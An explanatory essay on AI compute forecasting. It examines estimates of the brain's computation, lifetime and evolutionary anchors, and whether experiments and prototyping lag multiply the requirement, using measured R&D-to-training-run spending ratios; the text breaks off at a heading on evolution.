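# Does human-level AI need more computing power than estimates based on the human brain suggest?

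## Brain-equivalent compute and the claim that it is too low

Many AI forecasters estimate how much computation a human brain performs, then predict when machines will have as much. They are usually trying to predict human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. They used the brain as a benchmark because for decades it was the only known system with that ability. One objection is that human-level AI will need more computing power than the brain estimate suggests. Engineers rarely get a complicated thing right at the first attempt, so building a mind should take more computing power than running one. Evolution also searched for hundreds of millions of years before reaching the brain's present design, and AI developers may have to make up for some of that search. In one version of the objection, these considerations together raise the requirement a hundredfold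 to a thousandfold.

Hardware is a useful basis for forecasting AI if human-level AI is likely to appear around the time hardware matches the brain. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, described two extremes. The brain may use simple methods, so that whoever first assembles enough hardware will match it after a little experimenting, or it may depend on undiscovered algorithms that no realistic amount of hardware can replace. Most possibilities lie between these, and in most of them human-level AI is unusually likely to appear when hardware matches the brain. Hardware is also a practical basis for forecasts because, as the research group Epoch AI points out, computation comes in standard units, while "data" and "algorithms" do not, and several of the methods behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had computers large enough to make them competitive. An error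 in the brain estimate shifts the forecast date. Grace estimated that computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every four years. At that rate, a requirement 100 to 1,000 times higher would delay the forecast date by eight to twelve years.

### Units, and what the computation is for

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in a format akin to scientific notation. FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs a little under 10^20 FLOP. Because the quantities are so large and uncertain, writers on the subject mostly work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^17 is two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times, above 10^15. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to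 Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the V100, a graphics chip then costing about $10,000, at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The amount of compute needed depends on what it is for. Running compute is the computation needed to operate a finished AI system. Training compute is the total for the one run that produces that system. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a guide for lay readers, likens training to trial and error on a massive scale. A speech-recognition model, for example, receives a recording, guesses the words, gets the right answer, and repeats this millions of times. Training can take far more compute than running. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but needed about 10^19 FLOP, a billion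 times more, to train. Development compute is larger still, because it includes the final training run and every experiment, failed run and abandoned design that came before it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec already distinguished between training and running a mind in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He expected manufacturers to train robot minds on large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as anything that would fit in a robot, and then copy the results into any number of cheaper machines. His well-known prediction that suitable hardware would arrive in the 2020s was about the machine that runs the mind. Much of the dispute over brain-based forecasts comes from people treating an estimate of the compute needed to run a brain as an estimate of the compute needed to train one.

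### Moravec's retina

Brain-equivalent compute is the rate of computation, in FLOP/s, judged enough to do what a human brain does. Nobody can measure it directly, because neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic. Moravec instead estimated it by taking a part of the brain whose job computers could already do and scaling up the compute required for that job to the whole brain.

The piece was the retina, a sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. It contains about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the rest of the brain along a million nerve fibres. Moravec took each fibre to report an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and took the retina to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or one movement. Hence:

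100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. An instruction is not quite equivalent to a FLOP, so Grace used a conversion fitted to real computers to translate Moravec's figure into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

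Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to a problem as unusual as chess. If so, the estimate correctly predicts that the two players would be nearly equal. But Moravec offered no separate evidence for that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

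Both steps of the retina calculation are open to challenge. Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), points out that besides finding edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, signals the absence of something expected, and adapts to different lighting. Artificial neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, and even they do not reproduce everything a retina does. The second step, scaling up to the whole brain, is also uncertain, because the brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times the retina depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina figure then implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, and the network models imply 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gave the higher figures little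 weight, since the networks may well use far more computation than the task requires.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith, who carried out the study for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts, put most weight on a different method: count the brain's signals and put a price on each. A neuron signals by firing an electrical pulse, called a spike, down a long fibre that branches out to meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse nudges the voltage of the receiving neuron up or down, by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron fires in its turn. The computation needed to reproduce this traffic is then

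synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The first term, the number of synapses in the brain, is fairly well known to be 10^14 to 10^15. The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Recordings in living animals mostly show neurons firing between once every hundred seconds and ten times a second, but electrodes probably pick up the busier cells. The brain's energy use constrains the rate better. According to one calculation that Carlsmith relied on, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the entire brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore assumed an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

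In the simplest model, each signal arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, because the computer only adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving cell. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP per arrival, to cover complications such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. Multiplying by the number of arrivals per second gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

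The same range also has to cover other processes. Divided among the brain's 10^11 neurons, it allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for modelling whether the neuron fires. The top of that range covers models more elaborate than Carlsmith expected many computational neuroscientists to think necessary. Learning is more uncertain, though various models of it plausibly fit within the range. Carlsmith expected the brain's remaining signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, to add little to the total, because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common than spikes. Carlsmith's best-guess median for a model of this kind was about 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%.

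Others have done the same calculation and got higher numbers. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and by 100 firings per second to get 10^17 operations per second, then lowers this to 10^16 because brains do not run at full capacity. Most of the disagreement with Carlsmith is about the firing rate. Many estimates of this type are within a few orders of magnitude of one another, but they share a method, so their agreement is not evidence that the method is right.

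Several things would push the figure above 10^17. An average firing rate of ten per second would raise the top of the range tenfold. A higher synapse count, or learning rules that need more arithmetic, would also raise it. A more serious possibility is that a good model has to update every synapse continuously, whether or not a spike has arrived. At one update per millisecond, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. One group of researchers needed such a large artificial network to reproduce the behaviour of a single neuron that modelling the whole brain the same way could take about 10^21 FLOP/s.

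On the other side, neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a program might get the same results without modelling each of them. Engineers can also escape constraints that shaped the brain's evolution. The brain had to fit in a skull, run on about 20 watts and grow from a small genome, and evolution could only modify existing designs. Carlsmith found the arguments for a lower figure more compelling than those for a higher one. He compares estimating the brain's compute to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river but little about the fewest that would do.

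Physics sets a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary FLOP erase bits. According to Carlsmith, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. The true requirement could be higher, because the brain might not work by anything resembling FLOP, but Carlsmith thought this unlikely.

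### Matching a brain and copying one

There are also far larger estimates, but they mostly concern emulating a brain, which is a different project from building human-level AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it produces the same outputs as a brain from the same inputs, by whatever means. It calls the model an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the brain's internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

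The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends almost entirely on the level of detail. In a 2008 study that Zanichelli and colleagues take as their starting point, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would require anywhere from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s. Grace reports figures of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for the three levels of detail that participants in a workshop at the time found most plausible.

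Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the requirements for two models that need less compute. In one, each neuron is a single point that accumulates charge, leaks it and fires. In the other, each neuron has five electrically distinct compartments, and synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Simulating a human brain with the more detailed model would need a cluster in the class of xAI's Colossus, whose first 100,000 chips had a theoretical peak of over 10^20 low-precision FLOP/s. Neither model could form new lasting memories, because neither includes the slow changes in synapses that memory seems to require. Much of the compute goes to updating every neuron and synapse about every tenth of a millisecond. Software that made updates only when spikes occurred would cut the requirement by a couple of orders of magnitude or more, which partly explains why Carlsmith's estimate, based on counting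 spikes, is so much lower.

Memory and the links between chips may constrain such models more than FLOP/s do. Zanichelli and colleagues identify them as the main hardware bottlenecks at the scale of mammal brains. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Carlsmith's figures are for the FLOP/s that would suffice on a machine with adequate memory and communication.

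Forecasters use "brain-equivalent compute" to mean the compute needed to match what the brain does. Someone who thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is too low because a molecule-by-molecule model would need vastly more has to show that human intellectual work depends on that level of detail. The objection about prototyping and evolution doesn't require this premise. That objection is that developing a mind takes much more compute than running one, which could be true even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to run it.

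### From a rate to a lifetime

To compare the brain with the cost of building an AI system, forecasters need a total, and the simplest way to get one is to treat growing up as a training run. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, supposed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from birth to peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central rate this gives the lifetime estimate:

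10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The choice of 32 years makes little difference, since an 18-year upbringing would give about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The uncertainty in the brain's computing rate matters much more. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* uses a range of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which gives a total of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP.

The lifetime estimate counts the computation a brain does as it learns, but not what it took to produce a brain that could learn. A newborn's brain already has its layout, its rules for changing synapses, and perhaps some built-in expectations about faces, language and solid objects. Cotra was sceptical of the lifetime estimate as a guide to what AI would need. When she used it, she centred her forecast about three orders of magnitude higher, partly because of these inborn advantages and the trial and error researchers might need to supply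 them to a machine.

### The argument, premise by premise

The claim that brain-based estimates are too low can now take a definite form.

1. Doing the work of a human brain takes about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a human upbringing at that rate takes about 10^24 FLOP.
2. Developers will not succeed at the first attempt. They need repeated experiments, and these call for about ten times more computing power than a single successful attempt would.
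3. The brain's design is the product of a long evolutionary search. Developers start without that design, and making up for it costs another factor of ten to a hundred.
4. These factors multiply. Human-level AI therefore needs 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than the brain figure suggests.

The delay behind the second premise can be called prototyping lag, the time between the first machine powerful enough for a task and the point when that much power is cheap enough for repeated experiments. Moravec described something similar when he wrote that AI research would have to wait for affordable machines. In the third premise, the factor of ten to a hundred covers only the part of evolution's search that developers cannot avoid, not a full rerun of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41 FLOP. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky takes a related view, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological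 Anchors* in Astral Codex Ten. He holds that Moravec went wrong by ignoring training, and that the right benchmark for training lies somewhere between a human childhood and the whole of evolution.

The argument doesn't specify whether the factors multiply the rate of computation or the total. A reader could also mistakenly apply them to both.

| Starting figure | After the factor for experiments | After the factor for evolution |
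|---|---|---|
| Rate: 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^16 FLOP/s | 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Total: 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP |

The rate is a claim about how powerful a machine developers need, and the total is a claim about how much computation they must perform, at any speed. The two results match only for a project that lasts about 32 years, as long as the upbringing in the first premise. A laboratory that wanted to perform 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP within a year would need roughly 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about thirty times the figure in the upper row.

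The total includes the experiments, so it is an estimate of development compute, whereas outsiders' estimates for AI systems usually cover only the final training run. If experiments use nine-tenths of the compute, as a factor of ten would imply, then a total of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP leaves 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP for the final run.

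## Prototyping lag and the tenfold factor

Whether experiments justify a factor of ten depends on what people mean when they say that inventing a mind takes more computing power than running one.

They may be talking about price. The first machine as powerful as a brain will be rare, expensive and in demand from other users, so few people will be able to experiment with minds on it, and progress will be held up until the same power is cheap. Or they may mean that developers must train many full-size systems, most of which will disappoint, so the total cost is the cost of one run times the number of runs. Or they may mean that the first program that works will waste computation, as first versions usually do, and will need a bigger machine than its successors.

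The factor applies to a different quantity under each of these claims. If the obstacle is price, human-level AI needs no more computation than the brain estimate suggests, and only its arrival date changes. If researchers need repeated runs, the factor multiplies the total computation but not the speed of the machine required. If the first systems are crude, they need a faster machine, so the factor multiplies the rate of computation and probably the total as well. A forecaster can't simply include a separate factor for each claim, because price and repetition overlap. One sense of "cheap enough for experiments" is that a budget that once covered a single run now covers ten.

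### Turning a delay into a factor

If computing power doubles at a steady pace, a delay and a factor are two descriptions of the same growth:

factor = 2^(lag / doubling time)

A tenfold rise in computing power takes about 3.3 doublings, which is five years if power doubles every 18 months and two and a half years if it doubles every nine. The 18-month figure, which Moravec (1998) gave for the 1980s in *Power and Presence*, is the doubling time for the computing power that a fixed sum buys. The nine-month figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This total can grow faster than the power a fixed sum buys because buyers are also spending more.

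| Doubling time | What doubles | Time for a tenfold rise | Factor for a five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Power per dollar, 1950s to 1970s | 6.6 years | 6 |
| 18 months | Power per dollar, 1980s | 5 years | 10 |
| 12 months | Power per dollar, late 1990s | 3.3 years | 32 |
| 9 months | Power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5 years | 100 |

A forecaster who says only that prototyping will take five years could therefore mean a factor of six or a hundred. Which row applies depends on who is experimenting. A researcher with a fixed grant gains computing power only as prices fall, while a company with a growing budget gains it much faster. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a company's budget tripled every year and the price of computing halved every 18 months, its computing power would grow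 nearly fivefold each year, and a tenfold rise would take about a year and a half.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

The history of AI research is the best evidence that price can hold a field back. According to Moravec's *The big freeze* (1998), the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, less than he estimates for an insect. Computers improved enormously over those decades, but AI researchers moved to cheaper machines, and each step down in price roughly cancelled the progress in hardware. In the mid-1960s, American defence money gave them access to $10 million supercomputers. By the 1970s they had $1 million machines, by the early 1980s $100,000 minicomputers, and by the late 1980s $10,000 workstations.

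Around 1990 the budget per machine could not fall any further, and the computing power available to AI programs began to rise with the rest of computing. Personal computers offered 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997. Moravec connected this rise with the sudden appearance of programs that read text and recognised speech, and of robots that drove themselves across the country. Chess was an exception to the earlier freeze. It had enough prestige to attract large computer companies and specialist machine designers, and chess programs improved steadily throughout. Moravec suspected that petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering, where results pay for large computers, were also exceptions.

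By 1998 the fastest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to exceed his estimate for the brain within a decade, but doubted that anyone would use them for AI, because people were plentiful and much cheaper, while nothing else could run the physical simulations for which governments bought such machines. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than a human, at perhaps $1,000 for the "brain". Going from a $20 million machine to an equally powerful $1,000 one requires a 20,000-fold drop in price, or a little over 14 doublings of computing power per dollar. That would take about 14 years at the late 1990s rate of one doubling a year, or about 21 years at one doubling every 18 months.

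The gap between the best machines and the ones AI researchers used was similar. In 1998, AI programs ran on a few hundred MIPS, when some supercomputers were about ten thousand times as powerful. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec noted that several supercomputers could by then do more than 10 trillion operations a second, while the self-navigating vehicles that the company Seegrid was developing ran on about a billion, again a ten-thousandfold gap. The best example given for the price claim yields a factor far from ten.

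The size of that factor also depends on how much somebody is prepared to pay, as Moravec's own forecasts show. In 1974 he thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of Intel's new microprocessors and reach brain-level power in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade no such project was in sight, and he hoped instead for a supercomputer in about 20 years, built through an effort like that of the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s he had given up on that too and was forecasting when a $10,000 computer would be enough. His estimate of the brain's power also rose over this period, but much of the delay came from the smaller budgets he assumed.

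The economist Robin Hanson, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), asked an awkward question about all this. If progress follows the power of a typical researcher's computer, then a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered that taking the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories and giving it to the remaining 1% would have raised individual power a hundredfold, "about a seven year advantage", but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. (A hundredfold is 6.6 doublings, so the seven years assume a doubling every year.)

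He then built a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year. In year 1 the workstation has 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing power halves annually. A thousand researchers on workstations then succeed in year 20. If the funder dismisses half of them and doubles the computing power of the rest, the hardware is ready in year 19. With only ten researchers left, each using a $10 million supercomputer, it is ready in year 14.

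In this model, the prototyping lag is six years and the factor is a hundred, the ratio of the supercomputer's price to the workstation's. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could finish by year 14. He wrote that many contributions to a field come from luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the number of trials changes with the number of researchers. That criticism is fair, and it shifts the argument from the price of a machine to the number of attempts. Hanson also pointed out a weakness in the history, which is that many AI researchers had deliberately chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge rather than by computing power, so a faster machine might not have helped them much.

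The price of brain-equivalent computing power is a poor explanation for any wait today, whatever held back research in 1975. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) assumes that an Nvidia H800 chip, with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and that training runs achieve 15% to 35% of that peak. On those assumptions, achieving Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s takes three to seven chips and costs roughly $4 to $20 an hour, which is comparable to a wage. The 10^24 FLOP in the lifetime estimate costs about $1 million to $6 million. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for spike-counting models, both costs rise a hundredfold, and a lifetime of computation costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which large AI companies could still pay.

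### Raising many artificial children

If the obstacle is repetition, estimating the computing required means estimating the size of one attempt and the number of attempts. One forecaster guessed at both in 2017, starting from childhood. Young brains seem to do the heaviest part of their learning, building general models of the world, for between a few hours and more than half of each day, much of it during sleep. Over five years this adds up to one to three years of continuous brain-equivalent computing, so raising a machine to the level of a five-year-old would take that much. Developers would then need tens to thousands of such trials to find a design that could develop to match an average adult.

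A year at 10^15 FLOP/s is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The table uses round limits of ten and a thousand trials, with one case in between. The last column is the total compute, including a complete 32-year upbringing for the system that finally succeeds, divided by the lifetime estimate.

| Trials | Brain-years per trial | FLOP for all trials | Times one trial | Total as a multiple of the lifetime estimate |
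|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 × 10^23 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2 | 6 × 10^24 | 100 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10^26 | 1,000 | 96 |

The middle case is near ten only because both guesses are in the middle of wide ranges. Expecting a few dozen trials means multiplying the lifetime estimate by about two to five, while expecting several thousand means multiplying it by a hundred or more. The meaning of "tenfold" also depends on the unit. Ten trials use ten times as much computing power as one trial but less than a third as much as one upbringing, because the trials stop at age five.

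The same forecaster estimated that the trials would put 10 to 30 years between the first use of brain-equivalent computing power and human-level AI, assuming that few people would pay to run trials in parallel at first. The forecast assumed that the cost of computing would fall about tenfold per decade, so the same money would buy 10 to 1,000 times more computing by the end of the delay. If costs halved every 18 months instead, it would buy 100 to a million times more. The length of the delay depends on how many trials developers can afford to run at once, which has changed a great deal since 2017. At the rental prices above, the thousand trials in the bottom row would cost $110 million to $530 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024.

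Two assumptions make the guess high. The first is that developers start nearly every trial from scratch, because researchers in 2017 seldom reused trained components. They now do so routinely. In its estimates for OpenAI's o-series models, which the company made by further training existing ones, Epoch AI assumed that each took between 1% and 30% of the compute of the model underneath. The second assumption is that each trial is a full-size run, although the guess's author expected much of the work to need only months of computing on near-human hardware. The table also makes a large assumption in the other direction, that the machine's learning method is as good as the brain's. A machine would need such a method to learn as much as a child from the same amount of computation.

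### What developers spend on experiments

AI companies provide a better test than guesses about artificial children, because they run experiments before every major model and some of their spending is now known. According to reports on documents OpenAI showed investors, in 2024 the company spent $3 billion on compute for training, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research compute as one instalment of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two such instalments and added the resulting $2 billion to the training figure, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training. The total is the $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

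Epoch AI then estimated what OpenAI had paid for the final training runs of the models it released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For the largest, GPT-4.5, the researchers assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For the others, such as GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, they estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. The final runs came to about $500 million in total. The remaining nine-tenths of the R&D compute went on experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

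Data from one company in one year might be unrepresentative, but two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models the companies had released. The last column below divides R&D spending by spending on final runs, giving a measured ratio to compare with the tenfold factor.

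| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | R&D as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

The data support the factor of ten only loosely, although the match looks remarkably good for a number that people proposed without any of this data. The GPT-4.5 run would have cost $130 million if every input were at the low end of its range, and $1.2 billion if every input were at the high end. A large part of MiniMax's total is a guess about a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind those models.

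These figures also measure spending, whereas the argument is about computation. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs used the hardware twice as efficiently as its experiments (a purely illustrative figure), the final runs accounted for about 17% of the FLOP, and the factor drops from ten to a little under six.

Correcting for other omissions would raise the factor. A single year's spending leaves out the earlier research that the year's models depended on. If R&D spending triples every year, including all earlier years adds 50%, which raises a factor of ten to fifteen. A company's spending also leaves out the work of others that it learned from. Developers behind the leaders can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' outputs, or benefit from knowing that something is possible. Denain and Wu mention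 Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. MiniMax's low factor fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's factor does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

No comparable split is available for most other developers. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, but that figure does not separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI also says that experiments outweigh final runs at other laboratories.

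A company can change how it splits its budget between experiments and final runs without development becoming any harder. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI points out, although each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Shrinking the final run while research continues as before raises the measured factor. The figures therefore reflect what developers choose to spend on experiments when they have billions of dollars to divide, which is presumably more than the least they could have spent.

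### How small experiments replace large ones

Researchers can learn much of what they need from small models, because performance changes in a fairly regular way with size. So OpenAI's factor of ten does not mean that it trained ten full-size models and kept the best. Researchers instead train a series of smaller models with, say, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and measure each one's error in predicting text it has not seen. This error, called the loss, tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows. They fit the curve and extend it to 10^25 FLOP to estimate how good a full-size model would be before training it. To choose between two designs, they fit a curve to each and prefer the one with the lower predicted loss at full size.

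The three small runs in this example use 1.1% as much computing power as the full run. A laboratory could test ten ideas this way with about a tenth of the computing power of the final run, whereas ten full-size trials would need ten times as much as the final run. Experiments using nine times the computing power of the final run would cover more than 800 ideas. For a fixed number of ideas, then, extrapolation lowers the factor towards one. Measured factors stay well above one because developers have used the savings to test more ideas.

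Extrapolation works less well for some of the improvements that matter most. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular inventions. They ran ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a system and measure how much worse it gets. On small models, the inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, leaving a factor of more than 2,000 unexplained.

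MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, attributes much of the missing gain to inventions whose advantage grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls such methods "scale-dependent" because they reduce the loss by more, relative to older methods, in larger training runs. For example, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. Epoch AI found that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

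Someone with only a small computer could try a scale-dependent method, see almost no benefit and drop it. A series of runs at increasing sizes has a better chance of revealing the benefit, since the new method's curve will be steeper even where the two curves are close together. But the difference may be too small to see until the runs become expensive. Developers therefore need some large experiments, which keeps the factor from falling as far as the arithmetic of small runs would allow. This also supports part of the price claim, because researchers during the 1 MIPS freeze could not have recognised a method that helps only on a machine a million times as fast.

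### Will the first system be a crude one?

The crudeness claim is that the first program to reach human level may need far more computing power to run than later programs that do the same work, even without counting the experiments needed to develop it. In its strong form, the claim is that the first human-level AI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest computer cluster.

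Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, answered this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). People experiment far more on small clusters than on giant ones. If someone invents a learning algorithm that improves much faster with compute than current ones, the inventor could easily be a start-up or a university group. Such a group would probably try to reach human level on the machines it had. Adapting the algorithm to a giant cluster, and explaining it well enough for investors to pay for one, would be a separate, slower project.

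Byrnes expects human-level AI to need little hardware. He gave 75% odds that a single gaming graphics card from 2023, with about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a stricter test than doing nearly all ordinary intellectual work. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he extended the guess to training and expected a future kind of AI to learn from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022.

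Byrnes's gaming-card figure is for the hardware needed three years after the method becomes widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient, rather than for the first system. His *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every six to eight months. By the lag formula, three years at that pace would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 20 to 60. Nobody knows whether a new kind of AI would improve at the same pace, or whether the compute needed to run it would fall as quickly as the compute needed to train it. If both are true, the first version would need about 20 to 60 gaming cards, which many university departments could afford. Byrnes's reply is therefore compatible with a crude first version, as long as that version needs tens of times more compute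 than the later one, not millions of times more.

Byrnes's own list of doubts contains the best case for a factor of millions. He thought the most likely way for his estimate to be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more was that AI researchers would miss an important principle of the brain's design that greatly reduces the computation needed, and would make up for it with brute force. For this to make his estimate wrong, the principle would have to stay hidden for years after human-level AI arrives, but the first system would be hugely inefficient even if researchers found the principle soon afterwards. He also worried that people would find a needlessly complicated algorithm in which only one small part is useful. He gave this little weight because he expected someone to strip out the useless parts within three years, but the first version would still contain them.

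Well-funded companies also have a reason to use a large cluster. A company with a promising but wasteful method can spend a year making it ten times as efficient, or it can rent ten times as many chips now. With competitors close behind and tens of billions of dollars to spend, it will often rent the chips. An inefficient system on a large cluster would then reach human level before an efficient one on a small cluster. Language models have followed this pattern so far. The most capable ones have come from companies that own or rent enormous numbers of chips, and cheaper equivalents have followed.

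Byrnes could reply that the company needs some early sign that the method is promising. He expects the new kind of AI to go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability with very little further work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. No company would spend billions on a method that still seems irrelevant. He calls his expectation of a sudden jump unusual, and his argument depends heavily on it. If the method is instead useful for a while before it reaches human level, large companies will have time to notice it and scale it up.

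The distribution of chips supports Byrnes's view a little. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the five frontier developers with the most resources probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a small group with a good idea could find hardware elsewhere. But the chips outside those five companies are not necessarily being used for experiments on new kinds of AI, and a small group is likely to overlook methods that depend on scale. On present evidence, a large and wasteful first system seems more likely than a small and efficient one, mainly because developers currently improve AI by using large clusters. It is much harder to say how wasteful that system would be, and the arguments in this dispute give no particular reason to choose a factor of ten.

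### Where the factor of ten belongs

Only the claim about repetition is backed by measurements. Three developers spent between four and ten times as much on R&D compute as on their final training runs. The ratio is probably somewhat lower when measured in FLOP, and somewhat higher if it includes earlier years and research borrowed from competitors. "About ten" is a reasonable round number if it is understood to cover many experiments, most of them smaller than the final run, and to reflect companies' budget choices.

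The tenfold ratio comes from comparing the total computation used to develop language models with the computation used in their final training runs. It applies to the lifetime estimate only if developers of a brain-like AI would experiment in similar proportions, and if the final run would take about as much computation as a human upbringing. If both conditions hold, the evidence supports raising the total from 10^24 to about 10^25 FLOP. It gives no reason to raise the speed of the machine from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, since a laboratory can run ten times as many experiments by using the same computer for longer or by using ten such computers at once.

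## How much computation evolution used

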